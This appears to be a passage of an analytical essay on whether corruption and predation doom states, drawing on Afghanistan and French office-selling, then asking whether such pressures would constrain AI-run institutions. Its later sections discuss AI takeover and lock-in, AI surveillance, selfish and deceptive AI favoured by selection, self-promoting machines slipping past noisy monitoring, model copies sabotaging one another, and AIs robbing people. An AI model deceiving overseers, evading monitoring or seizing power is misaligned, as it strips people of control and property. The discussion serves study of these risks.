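Corruption is therefore part of one cause, though SIGAR considers it a long-standing problem that "fundamentally undermined the Afghan state". It did so partly by making enemies for the government. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) quotes the British general Nick Carter on Gul Agha Sherzai, a governor of Kandahar who told foreign troops that his personal rivals were Taliban. The troops believed him and attacked the rivals, which drove people to join the insurgency. Corruption also weakened the government's own side. Insiders took about $982 million from Kabul Bank, which handled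 the salaries of soldiers and police. The researcher Antonio Giustozzi told SIGAR that this was "not a state you would want to die for" unless you were profiting from it.

Yet predation sometimes kept order locally. Abdul Raziq, a police commander in Kandahar, was widely accused of torture and killings. The American general Dan Bolger said there was "absolute security" where Raziq was in charge, because he killed anyone who crossed him. That lasted until the Taliban assassinated Raziq in 2018.

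The Afghan government had been corrupt for most of its existence, so corruption cannot explain why it collapsed only after American support declined. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) puts the decision to withdraw first among six short-term causes and lists corruption among eight long-term ones. The United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019 but limited them after signing an agreement with the Taliban in 2020. In May 2021 it also withdrew the contractors who kept the Afghan air force flying. The government relied on foreign donors for nearly 80% of public spending.

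Most likely, corruption left the government weak and American support hid the weakness. But an honest government equally dependent on foreign aircraft might also have lost. SIGAR's evidence is not enough to settle this, because it comes largely from interviews with officials and experts, some of whom had reason to blame others.

The case weakens the later steps of the argument more than it weakens step 1. In 2009 the American envoy Richard Holbrooke publicly called corruption a "huge recruiting opportunity for the Taliban", so President Hamid Karzai had good reason to know the danger. The following year, investigators arrested Mohammad Zai Salehi, a senior official in Karzai's administration. Salehi telephoned Karzai from his cell and was free within six hours, and the administration then began dismantling the investigators' unit. Junior officials went to court for stealing thousands of afghanis,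 the local currency, while senior officials accused of stealing millions escaped prosecution.

According to SIGAR, fighting corruption required the help of the people whose power depended on it. Karzai also left office in 2014, seven years before the Afghan government collapsed, so he did not suffer the final consequence of protecting them.

### The sale of offices in France

The French monarchy sold public offices for more than two and a half centuries. In 1522, Francis I set up a treasury department to handle the sales when he needed money for his wars in Italy. Buyers became judges, tax officials and notaries. The sales were legal, so they were not bribery, but buyers acquired public authority as an investment. They recovered the price through salaries, tax exemptions and fees from the people they dealt with, and the highest posts also conferred noble rank.

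The crown borrowed money by selling offices. From 1604, a holder who paid a sixtieth of the office's official value each year could leave it to an heir. Suppose an office sells for 1,000 coins and carries a salary of 50 a year. The holder pays back about 17 a year, so the crown borrows 1,000 coins at a net cost of 33 a year, or 3.3%. That was a low rate for kings who had often defaulted on their debts. The calculation leaves out the taxes the holder no longer pays and the fees the public pays.

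In the 1620s and early 1630s, the sale of public offices brought in more than a quarter of the French crown's revenue by some estimates, and it helped pay for France's part in the Thirty Years' War. The historian William Doyle estimates in *Venality* (1996) that about 70,000 offices were in private hands by the time the practice ended.

France's system of selling government offices was hard to reform because the crown owed every holder the price of the office. In 1771 the chancellor, René de Maupeou, replaced the judges of the highest court in Paris with salaried ones, but Louis XVI brought the old judges back three years later. They resisted new taxes in 1787. The treasury suspended payments in August 1788, and a year later the new National Assembly abolished the sale of offices and promised to compensate the owners.

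Selling offices contributed to the crisis because it sheltered wealthy people from taxes and protected the judges who blocked reform. But debts from the American war and a bad harvest also contributed, and the practice had already lasted through ten reigns.

A delay that long matters for the five-step argument because only an exceptionally patient ruler would have given up good revenue in 1604 to avoid a collapse 185 years later, in 1789. To a ruler with a yearly discount factor of 0.95, losing a million coins in 185 years is as bad as losing about 76 today. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is as bad as losing about 156,000.

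### When sharing privileges keeps the peace

*Violence and Social Orders* (2009), by Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast, offers a reason why peace can last when several groups can use violence and none can disarm the rest, as has been the case in most societies, past and present. The groups' leaders keep the peace by dividing up privileges such as trade monopolies, land and offices. These privileges are worth more in peacetime, so everyone who holds one has a reason not to fight. North, Wallis and Weingast call this a "limited access order" because it works by keeping other people from getting the privileges.

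Suppose two armed leaders each earn 10 coins a year from a trade monopoly. If one attacks, he has an even chance of taking both monopolies, which would yield 16 a year after the damage from fighting, and his soldiers cost him 4. Attacking is worth 8 − 4 = 4, less than the 10 he already earns, so he keeps the peace. A reformer then ends the corrupt monopolies by opening trade to everyone, which leaves each leader with 3 coins. If the winner of a war could bring the monopolies back, attacking would still be worth 4, so the reform leads to war.

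Afghanistan fits this theory in part. The organisers of the Bonn conference in 2001 gave faction leaders a place in the new order to prevent another civil war among them. This may have worked, but according to SIGAR it also put abusive men back in power and helped revive the Taliban, whom the conference had excluded. Ghani later sidelined regional leaders and concentrated decisions in his own office, which SIGAR thinks weakened their support for the government. Taking away such privileges can be dangerous, as it was with the Congolese rebels who turned to plunder when they could no longer collect taxes.

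The theory does not imply that all corruption helps keep the peace. A ruler could stop a clerk from charging bribes for birth certificates without risking a war, because those bribes don't buy any general's loyalty. North and his co-authors also argue that a country can open up safely once the law binds its elites, its organisations can outlive their founders and somebody has firm control of the armed forces. A ruler who could disarm every rival would not need to buy peace, but would also have one less reason to share anything.

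### Comparing hundreds of premodern states

Luke Kemp makes the broadest historical case for step 1 in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls societies built on domination "Goliaths", and argues that they arise where rulers can seize a resource such as stored grain, monopolise the best weapons and stop people from leaving. Elites then take more and more, compete with one another for the proceeds and leave the population poorer. This weakens the society until a drought or invasion it could once have survived destroys it. Kemp also argues that ordinary people were often better off after a collapse, and cites evidence that people grew taller after the fall of Rome.

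*Moral Collapse and State Failure* (Blanton et al., 2020) provides a rough test of whether less dominating states last longer. It scores 30 premodern states on public services, honest administration and limits on rulers. The main policies of the more authoritarian states lasted 152 years on average, compared with 166 for those of the better-governed states. With so few states, chance could easily produce that gap. The authoritarian states had more tax revolts, factional violence and succession crises, but they generally survived them.

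The two kinds of state differed more in how they ended. Of the 19 states in this comparison, the better-governed ones more often suffered a major collapse, in which the government fell, farms failed and the population shrank. Blanton and colleagues suggest that these states depended on taxpayers' trust and had tied regions together through roads and markets, so the government's failure did more damage. People in an authoritarian state had received little from it, so they lost less when it fell.

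Blanton and colleagues trace four of the collapses to rulers who abandoned their duties: those of Ming China, Mughal India, the Roman Empire at its height and Venice. This is hard to accept as a full explanation because of the long delays between neglect and collapse. In Ming China, the neglect began soon after 1400, but the dynasty lasted until 1644. In the 1620s, Venice's governing council failed to punish the family of the doge, the head of state, for breaking the rules, but the republic survived until Napoleon arrived in 1797. Blanton and colleagues also chose these four cases because they fit the explanation, so the cases illustrate it without testing it.

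*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a state's risk of ending changes with age. It applied survival analysis, the method medical researchers use to study the risk of death, to hundreds of premodern states. A state's risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last for millennia. A person's risk of dying, by comparison, doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's account of the study. An earlier study of 42 empires had found no effect of age, according to Resilience, but the new pattern appeared in two separate databases.

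Corruption or inequality that slowly weakened states could explain a rise in risk over two centuries, but so could exhausted soil, and the study does not show which process was at work. The levelling off may occur without any state becoming safer, because fragile states tend to end sooner and leave mostly sturdy ones behind. Suppose half of all new states have a constant 1% chance of ending each year and the other half a constant 0.2% chance. After 200 years, about 13% of the fragile states and 67% of the sturdy ones remain, and the average annual risk among survivors has fallen from 0.6% to about 0.33%.

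The definition of an ending also matters. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which hosts one of the databases, has a strict version that counts a state as ended only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. By that standard, neither the French Revolution nor the Taliban's victory ended a state. The Taliban even kept most lower-ranking civil servants in their jobs. This database therefore leaves out many events that threaten a ruler's hold on power.

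### The collapses people remember

Remembered cases are a poor guide to whether corruption destroys states, because people seldom write about a corrupt government in the years when nothing happens to it. Reading about Commodus fighting as a gladiator, or about Versailles on the eve of the revolution, may make it seem obvious that corruption does.

Suppose 80 of 100 states are corrupt and 20 are honest, and a quarter of each kind collapse. Then 20 corrupt states and 5 honest ones collapse. Someone who studies only the collapsed states will find that 80% were corrupt and may conclude that corruption was the cause, although corrupt states were no more likely to collapse. To find out whether corruption matters, one also has to count the 60 corrupt states that survived.

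The written record is also biased. In imperial China, each dynasty usually compiled the official history of the one it had replaced, and it had a motive to describe the last emperors as idle and greedy. Much of what historians know about the failings of late Ming rulers comes from sources compiled or edited under their successors, the Qing. Corruption is also easier to notice after a government falls, because its files are open and people no longer fear its officials.

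The historical record is also biased because many failed states are poorly documented. Sánchez de la Sierra quotes the sociologist Charles Tilly, who observed that most European attempts to build a state since 1500 had failed and that "only the positive cases are well-documented". If many of the forgotten states were predatory and short-lived, surviving records make predation look safer than it was. Missing states could also explain part of the rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found over the first two centuries of a state's life, because a database that omits states which lasted only a few years will understate the risk to young states.

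These biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. CSER plans to add missing states to its database and record how and why each one ended. Researchers would still need to measure each state's corruption without knowing how long the state lasted.

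## Whether the causes that ended corrupt states would act on systems run by AI

Every state so far has depended on people to grow food, collect taxes and fight wars. Rulers lost power when they grew old and died, when a rival defeated them, or when enough of the people they depended on stopped cooperating. If AI systems took over the work of farmers, soldiers and officials, several of these dangers could disappear together, and past states would be a poor guide to how long the new ones could last.

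In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in detail that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They say much less about whether anyone would build such institutions.

The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the edition published by the research organisation Forethought, assumes that AGI exists and that its builders can align it, meaning make it want what the institution wants. It also assumes that nobody on Earth can challenge the institution's military or economic power. The paper is less certain about alignment than about the rest of the argument, but says people could probably solve it with enough time and money.

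### Strikes, revolts and disloyal officials

Farmers who stop planting and soldiers who go home can ruin a state that depends on them. Finnveden and colleagues point out that once loyal AI systems produce a state's goods and command its army, people can harm it only by actively working against it. That removes the main restraint in Olson's and Thompson's models, where the strong party holds back because it lives off what other people produce.

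A government can stop most revolts if it learns of them in advance. Past governments relied on informers, who cost money and could change sides. Finnveden and colleagues consider what it would cost to have an AI system watch each person instead. In 2022, eight of the chips that run AI models cost about $10 an hour to rent, and together they could probably do at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. Renting them would cost about $88,000 a year per person watched, which no government could afford. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so the yearly cost per person would be about $2,400 after 20 years at the slowest of those rates, or about $290 after ten years at the fastest.

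These figures assume that software good enough to replace an informer would run on that hardware. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could probably manage with far less surveillance, because it might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, organising a rival power or escaping into space.

If one institution governed the whole Earth, people could not leave for a better-run country and would have no other government to compare it with. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

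Some rebellions succeed because the state's own supporters start them or let them happen. A state whose officials and soldiers were loyal AI systems would not face rebellions of this kind. Afghan soldiers had little reason to die for a government that stole from them, but an AI system built to defend the government would not need a reason to do so.

The same change would remove one of the main uses of corruption. In selectorate theory, an autocrat gives generals and ministers a chance to enrich themselves because he needs their support. A ruler with loyal machines doesn't need their support and can stop buying it. Corruption at the top might fall sharply without making anyone else better off, because the ruler would keep the money.

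### Death, changes of mind and disasters

Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power before old age would end their rule. An AI ruler would gain more than a human ruler who stopped ageing, because stored copies would also protect it from accidents and assassination.

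Because an AI system has to keep learning about the world, its values might still change if they are intertwined with its other knowledge, as people's values seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions, such as starting an unaltered copy of the original system to judge hard cases, or letting several copies vote.

Suppose five copies of an AI vote on a major decision, and each has a 10% chance of having drifted from its original goals. If they drift independently, the chance that three or more have drifted is under 1%. But if all five have met the same persuasive argument, they may all drift together, and voting would give no protection. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a cautious institution could keep its systems away from any argument that unsettled them. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

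An AI ruler also faces a kind of succession problem whenever it replaces itself with a more capable system, because it has to judge the loyalty of a successor that may be able to fool it. It can avoid this problem by never upgrading, but that is safe only if nobody else upgrades either.

Droughts and other disasters have ended states that corruption may already have weakened. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a risk of about 1 in 10,000 that a natural disaster will cause human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, a civilisation would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. The claim that an institution could last for millions of years therefore depends on AI systems being much hardier than people. They might be, since they don't need crops and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun.

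### Loyal institutions can still be predators

Corruption requires a disloyal official, and an institution whose AI agents all share its goals has none. *AGI and lock-in* assumes such agents, so its argument gives no reason to expect a corrupt AI system to last. The argument does give a reason to expect that a predatory system could last, since an institution can be honest internally and still rob people outside it.

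If alignment is imperfect, AI systems could be disloyal, as human officials have been. Using copies of a single model would not solve this problem. In Anthropic's experiment with a shared computer, copies of the same model sabotaged one another because they had different instructions. Finnveden and colleagues do not discuss whether institutions would be stable after a takeover by unaligned AI systems. They say their main uncertainty about outside threats is hacking, which might do worldwide damage if one system controls everything.

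Others doubt that anything would last so long. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson responds to a similar claim by the philosopher William MacAskill, arguing that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the claim that such a power would last forever, but it would not help anyone living under one now. MacAskill returned to the subject in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In a summary published by Forethought, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he lists institutions enforced by AGI among the developments that could make early choices last, but says he is "not very confident" that such events will occur.

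AI could also make bad systems fail sooner. Finnveden and colleagues expect it to speed up technological and social change, and with them wars and shifts of power. France made offices inheritable in 1604 and abolished their sale 185 years later. If events moved 100 times faster, that delay would be less than two years. A ruler with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 would then weigh losing a million coins at the end of the delay like losing about 910,000 today, compared with 76 at the original speed. This strengthens the optimists' case, because even a fairly impatient ruler would have reason to care about the collapse. But the speedup would not help if an AI that thought 100 times faster also grew impatient 100 times faster.

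### What rivals correct

Rivals ended some brutal states quickly. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Rivalry can also hold back corruption more slowly, as honest groups outgrow corrupt ones.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. One has 90 honest members and 10 cheats, and it prospers. The other has 10 honest members and 90 cheats, and it stagnates. In both groups, cheats do better than their honest neighbours:

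| | Honest members before | Honest members after | Honest share before | Honest share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest group | 90 of 100 | 153 of 180 | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly cheating group | 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 10% | 5% |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 158 of 280 | 50% | 56% |

The honest share falls in each group but rises overall, because the mostly honest group has grown so much. Biologists call this multilevel selection. If the mostly honest group were the only one in the world, its honest share would fall from 90% to 85%. A single AI system that governed everything would face the same decline if its agents were not fully loyal. Even with two groups, the overall rise lasts only while honest groups keep outgrowing the others or new honest groups form, because the share of cheats is growing inside both.

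Competition between groups favours whatever makes a group grow, which need not be honesty. Suppose the cheating group lives by raiding the honest one. The honest group stays at 100 members, 85 of them honest, while the raiders grow to 180, of whom 9 are honest. The honest share of the two groups combined falls from 50% to 34%. So competition among several AI systems would restrain corruption only if corrupt systems grew more slowly than honest ones or lost to them.

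### What competition would favour among AI systems

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would favour selfish AI systems. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that some spread more than others, and that later generations resemble earlier ones. AI systems can meet these conditions, since companies release many different models, abandon the less successful ones and build new versions from old. An agent willing to lie or break a law when it won't be caught has options that a scrupulous agent lacks. Hendrycks therefore expects competing companies and governments to end up with agents that deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

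In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Domestic dogs meet them too, and many breeds are gentle and obedient because people did not let aggressive animals breed. Similarly, people still decide which AI systems to copy, release or scrap, and can choose the honest ones. Boudry and Friederich add that flying became safer despite fierce competition between airlines, because passengers and regulators demanded it. Pan Am's security failures, which the Lockerbie bombing exposed in 1988, helped to bankrupt it.

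The comparison with airlines applies to corruption only where the people who choose the agent also suffer from its misconduct. Passengers avoid dangerous airlines because they would be in danger themselves. But a construction company may profit from an agent that bribes city officials, while the taxpayers who overpay for a bridge have no say in which agent the company uses. This market pressure would produce agents loyal to their owners, which would protect the owners from embezzlement but not protect anybody else. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI.

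An AI agent might also work out what people are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an agent must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selection made it selfish. This is a good answer to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but a deceptive agent that arose in some other way would be just as dangerous.

They agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. Selection could then make the systems selfish, which would be a grave danger. They and Hendrycks therefore disagree largely about who will control the copying.

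### Machines that make more of themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people have lost part of that control. Firms buy machines and decide how much electricity to give them. The software in each machine determines how much of its output is goods for people and how much is new machines running the same software. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and spends the rest of its output on goods, while a self-promoting machine makes more than one replacement. Self-promotion is close to corruption, because the machine multiplies by using production that people have entrusted to it.

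If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can eliminate self-promoting machines, because nobody will pay for them and the firms that own them will cut their electricity. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the self-promoting ones get as much electricity as the rest and spread.

The harder case is in between, where buyers see how many copies a machine made, but with some error. Suppose small errors are common and larger ones become steadily rarer, up to a fixed limit. Suppose also that buyers scrap a machine's copies whenever the count is higher than an efficient machine could ever show. The table works out what happens to a few self-promoting machines:

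| Largest possible error | Copies made per machine | Chance that buyers scrap them | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.05 | 12.5% | −8.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.05 | 1.01 | 2% | −1.0% |
| 0.05 | 1.002 | 0.08% | +0.1% |

Better monitoring stops the larger cheats, but smaller ones still get through. A line of machines that grows by 0.5% a generation is about 140 times as large after 1,000 generations. Ely and Szentes prove that with any error, however small, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people have nothing to consume. The efficient economy is unstable and the one taken over by self-promotion lasts, which is the reverse of step 1.

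The proof applies only if the largest errors are very rare. If every error up to 0.10 were equally likely, a machine that made 1.01 copies would be caught 5% of the time, and scrapping its copies would be enough to stop it from spreading.

Buyers in the model also never scrap copies that an efficient machine might have made, but a regulator could. Suppose the regulator scrapped every batch with a count above 1.05, with the errors used in the table and a limit of 0.10. Efficient machines would lose 12.5% of their batches, and cheats making 1.01 copies would lose 18%. The cheats would then decline by about 5% a generation relative to the efficient machines. The regulator would have to accept a lot of waste and be honest itself.

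### Whether good values can compete

Even a perfectly aligned AI system might lose to one with worse values. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons competition might go badly.

In one case, the competitors all end up worse off and would be glad to stop. For example, if two builders each pay a 10-coin bribe and win the same contracts they would have won without bribing, both would gain from an enforceable ban. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because better technology may make agreements easier to keep.

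In the other case, good values are a handicap. An agent that wants to help people can usually copy whatever strategy works for its rivals and use the gains for different ends. But it may refuse to lie or exploit anyone, and it may have to protect fragile humans. Carlsmith's most worrying example is a "locust-like" agent that wants only to grow and consume. It might burn a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster. It would not want an agreement to stop, because it values the burning itself.

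Whether locusts would win depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space, which nobody knows. One commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage, and so expected locusts to reduce the value of the future by only about 20%.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require substantial limits on competition, but worries that enforcing those limits could bring tyranny or stagnation. An authority strong enough to keep locusts out would also have no rivals that might correct its own corruption.

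### One ruler, several rivals or many small agents

A single AI ruler with loyal machines would face the fewest of the pressures that ended corrupt states. Strikes, desertion, succession and invasion would threaten it much less, and the remaining threats would be hacking, hidden flaws in its own goals and gradual drift. Such a ruler could prey on people for a very long time. It would not need this much security from the start, since Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could first make itself safe for a few decades and use that time to extend its life to centuries.

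If there were several rival AI systems, each could still lose a war, or lose people to a better-run neighbour for as long as people were useful to them. These pressures might not last either. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design an AI system to enforce a compromise between them, and give it the military power to do so. That could prevent ruinous wars, but it would also replace several rulers with one.

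Small agents that work for people, such as the port authority's auditor, are in much the same position as human officials. Their owners can dismiss them, customers can go elsewhere, and a company that relies on corrupt agents can lose to a competitor that doesn't. The causes that ended corrupt governments therefore apply most fully to the AI agents with the least power. These causes would weaken if the agents began to copy themselves without supervision, or if so much came to depend on them that switching them off would do too much harm.

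## The premises a powerful agent would need before it penalised corruption and predation

Even an agent that feared the collapse of its system might not respond by punishing offenders. It might move its wealth elsewhere, take a share of the bribes or decide that the collapse was too far off to matter. Before people could rely on its self-interest, all of the following would have to be true:

1. The agent has a lasting stake in the system.
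2. It cannot do as well by replacing, leaving or exploiting the system.
3. It can recognise the offence.
4. Penalties reduce the offence, and work better than the alternatives.
5. The agent's own enforcers stay honest.
6. The agent applies the rule to itself.

An agent might also penalise corruption without any stake in the system, if it objects to corruption for its own sake.

### When penalising pays

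Suppose port inspectors take bribes to let goods through without duty. Let D be the damage this does to everyone who depends on the port, and e the agent's share of that damage, from 0 to 1. Penalties prevent a fraction q of the offence and cost the agent k. The agent may also receive some of the bribe money, r, and it loses that income as bribery falls. Penalising pays if

q·e·D > k + q·r.

With D = 100 coins, q = 0.5 and k = 10, an agent that receives no bribe money gains from penalising only if it bears more than 0.2 of the damage. If the inspectors pass it 30 coins, penalties also cost it 15 coins of income, and its share must exceed 0.5. The table shows how other changes affect the result:

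| Situation | Share of the damage the agent must bear |
|---|---|
| It receives no bribe money | More than 0.2 |
| It receives 30 coins of bribe money | More than 0.5 |
| It receives none, but bribed enforcers halve q to 0.25 | More than 0.4 |
| It receives none, but the damage comes in 10 years | More than 0.57 |
| It receives none, but the damage comes in 20 years | More than 1.64 (impossible) |

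The last two rows use a yearly discount factor of 0.9. These invented figures show how penalties can be worth imposing for the port but not for the agent. In the first row, penalties cost 10 coins and save the port's users 50. An agent that bears a tenth of the damage would save only 5 coins, so imposing the penalties would leave it 5 coins worse off.

The agent must also gain more from penalising than from any alternative. An agent that bears 40% of the damage gains 10 coins by penalising. If it could instead pay 15 coins for a system that collects duties automatically and stops 90% of the bribery, it would gain 21 coins and have no reason to punish anyone.

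The agent weighs its own offences differently because it keeps everything it takes and bears only part of the damage. Suppose it could embezzle 60 coins and cause the same 100 coins of damage. It would refrain only if its share of the damage exceeded 0.6. An agent with a share of 0.4 gains 10 coins by penalising the inspectors and another 20 by embezzling, so it does both. In this example, every agent with a share between 0.2 and 0.6 punishes others for damage it is willing to do itself.

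### Agents with nothing to lose

Many AI agents have no lasting interest in any outcome. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi says that property rights don't make sense for a model like Claude Opus 4.5, but do for AI systems whose desires persist across contexts. An agent that clears one shipment through a port and has no goals afterwards gains nothing if the port is free of corruption next year.

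People could give a more persistent agent a reason to obey the law by letting it own property. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and has a 30% chance of seizing enough resources to make 100 of them. If a failed revolt leaves it with none, revolting gets it 30 paperclips on average. An AI that isn't allowed to own anything gets none by obeying the law, so it revolts. If it could earn wages and buy 40 paperclips, it would do better by working. But if its chance of success rose above 40%, revolting would get it more, so the same wages are less likely to deter a more powerful agent.

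### Foreseeing a collapse and letting others pay for it

In step 2 of the five-step argument, an agent foresees that corruption will ruin its system. *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture*, a 2026 essay drafted with Claude Opus 4.8, argues that a dominant agent could foresee this and still not stop. The essay imagines a society of equally brilliant artificial minds that share a limited supply of computing power and learn from one another's different approaches. None is greedy or foolish, but one gets slightly ahead, uses its lead to acquire more computing power, and gradually crowds out the rest.

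Corruption and predation harm other agents first. The dominant agent suffers later, once it has used up the shared supply and has no other minds left to learn from. It can foresee these losses, but it can also shift them onto others or delay them beyond the period it cares about, in which case stopping would leave it worse off.

A powerful agent may be able to reduce e, its own share of the damage, without reducing the damage itself. Suppose bribery at the port does 100 coins of damage and the agent's share is 0.4, so it loses 40. Penalising the bribery would cost it 10 coins and halve its loss to 20, for a total of 30. If it could instead spend 5 coins moving its business to another port and so cut its share to 0.1, it would lose 15 in total, so it would move and leave the bribery unpunished.

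Better foresight helps the agent do this, because it knows when to move. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the agent being impatient. It is weaker for an agent with nowhere to go, such as the ruler of the whole Earth, and the essay accepts that restraint can become rational once an agent cannot escape the collapse. Even then, the agent might be able to make people bear the losses.

The essay proposes that everyone else adopt a rule limiting whoever gets ahead. It predicts that all the agents would accept this rule because none of them knows who will be on top. That reasoning works in a society of equals, but it would not persuade an AI that already knew it was stronger than the people proposing the rule. The essay also warns that a dominant agent could hide what it is doing, for example by convincing the others that they too are about to rise or by blaming somebody else for their losses,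 in which case they might never demand the rule.

### Law as protection against other strong agents

A group of strong AI systems would have another reason to penalise theft, because each could become a victim of the others. This is the most promising form of the self-interest argument, and it does not require the AI systems to care about people or even trade with them.

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares choosing future robots with choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have little labour to offer, so they care more about whether the inhabitants respect their property than about the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people could similarly live off their property among far more capable robots, as long as the robots use the same law with people as among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that modest savings could support many descendants if property rights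 remain secure. One reader of the earlier post objected that such a law would also need an effective way to stop anyone from centralising power.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains that if no agent is stronger than all the others combined, a large group can protect its members by committing to defend any of them against attack. A few agents that want to rob a minority then have to recruit most of the group in secret, and anyone they approach may report them. As in the coalition model described earlier, the robbers would also have to fear becoming the next victims.

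*The case for AI property rights* (Guive Assadi, 2026) notes that Alaska has roughly $1 trillion in private and state wealth, which the other 49 states could take by amending the constitution or winning a war. Assadi thinks they don't, mainly because property throughout the country would then seem unsafe. People would also work and invest less, so even the states that kept their property would find less to buy. On this view, AI systems would leave people's property alone even if they had no use for human labour.

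How strong this restraint is depends on how much one robbery raises the risk of another. Suppose ten equally strong AI systems own 100 coins each, and people own 100 coins between them. Robbing the people would give each AI 10 more coins, for a total of 110. If the robbery also raised each AI's chance of later losing everything by more than about 9 percentage points, it would not be worthwhile.

If people own 900 coins and ten AI systems own 10 each, robbing the people would raise each AI's holdings from 10 coins to 100. The robbery would be worthwhile unless it brought at least a 90% chance of losing everything. Fear of setting a precedent therefore deters robbery least when people still own most of the wealth. The most dangerous time would be after machines can replace human workers but before they own much.

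This argument supports penalties for predation better than penalties for corruption. An AI that owns land would want to stop anyone from seizing it and to punish a clerk who took bribes to alter the land register, but it might still want a planning office it could bribe. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* uses "law" only for rules that stop some agents from dominating others, and notes that actual law can be badly corrupt.

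### Rights that make peaceful trade worthwhile

Matthew Barnett and the law and philosophy scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein want to give AI systems a stake in the law by granting them legal rights. Barnett (2024), in a comment on *AI Rights for Human Safety*, predicts that AI systems that legally own property would have a strong interest in keeping the legal system stable and predictable. He expects people to grant such rights, partly because legal systems have extended rights to more and more groups since ancient times. *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that an AI with rights could negotiate openly for what it wants, whereas one that fears being shut down has a reason to hide its aims.

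*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from present law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. A company will want to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI will want to prevent that. In the paper's model, each side does best by attacking, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Legal penalties would do little to deter the AI because it already expects to be shut down.

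One proposal would give AIs three rights: to make contracts, to own property and to sue for harm. People might then pay an AI in computing power for a cancer treatment, and both sides would gain. Courts could enforce many small contracts like this, and the expected income from future ones would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. Courts could not enforce a promise by each side not to destroy the other, because the victim would not be there to sue. Once an AI has property and income, a court can also fine it or bar it from certain trades.

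Peace is still only one of two equilibria in the revised model. If either side expects an attack, it does better to attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting AI systems rights early, while the systems are still weak. People would have to give something up to do this, which would make it a believable sign that they intend to cooperate.

A simple model of war shows why enemies can usually find a settlement they both prefer. Suppose a war would destroy 20 of the 100 coins in existence, and each side has an even chance of winning the other 80. Each expects 40 coins from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40.

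The same arithmetic is less comforting when the AI is much stronger than people. If it has a 95% chance of winning, it expects 76 coins from war and people expect 4, so both sides would prefer a peace that gave the AI 95 coins and people 5. An AI that got this division by threatening war would be a predator by the definition used here, even though nobody fought. As the AI becomes more certain of winning, and better at fighting without destroying anything, it can demand almost everything.

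Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails for an arbitrarily powerful AI, which could attack people while losing almost nothing and would gain nothing by trading with them. It could also fail for a less powerful AI if people used up something the AI was short of, such as energy, as in the earlier example of the mining town. An AI short of computer chips might still hire people, because people don't consume chips. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be very powerful to have no reason to cooperate, because even people who were losing to it could destroy resources it wanted. They suggest preparing an emergency system that would cripple chip production if an AI attacked.

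The proposal is mainly useful for AI systems that people can still hurt, and people can do little to hurt a powerful agent as defined here. Trade also gives an AI a reason not to rob its own customers, but it gives the AI little reason to punish an official who robs someone else's customers.

### AI systems that protect one another and exclude people

Even if AI systems upheld property rights to protect themselves, they could restrict those rights to AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not alarm the neighbours, because they don't infer that the farmer will rob them next. AI systems might distinguish between one another and people in the same way. In the coalition model, too, the three strong systems could expel people without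 endangering one another.

If each AI thinks that robbing people would raise its own risk of being robbed by only 1%, the AIs gain from the robbery in both of the ten-AI examples above. People's protection therefore depends entirely on whether AI systems regard them as a special case.

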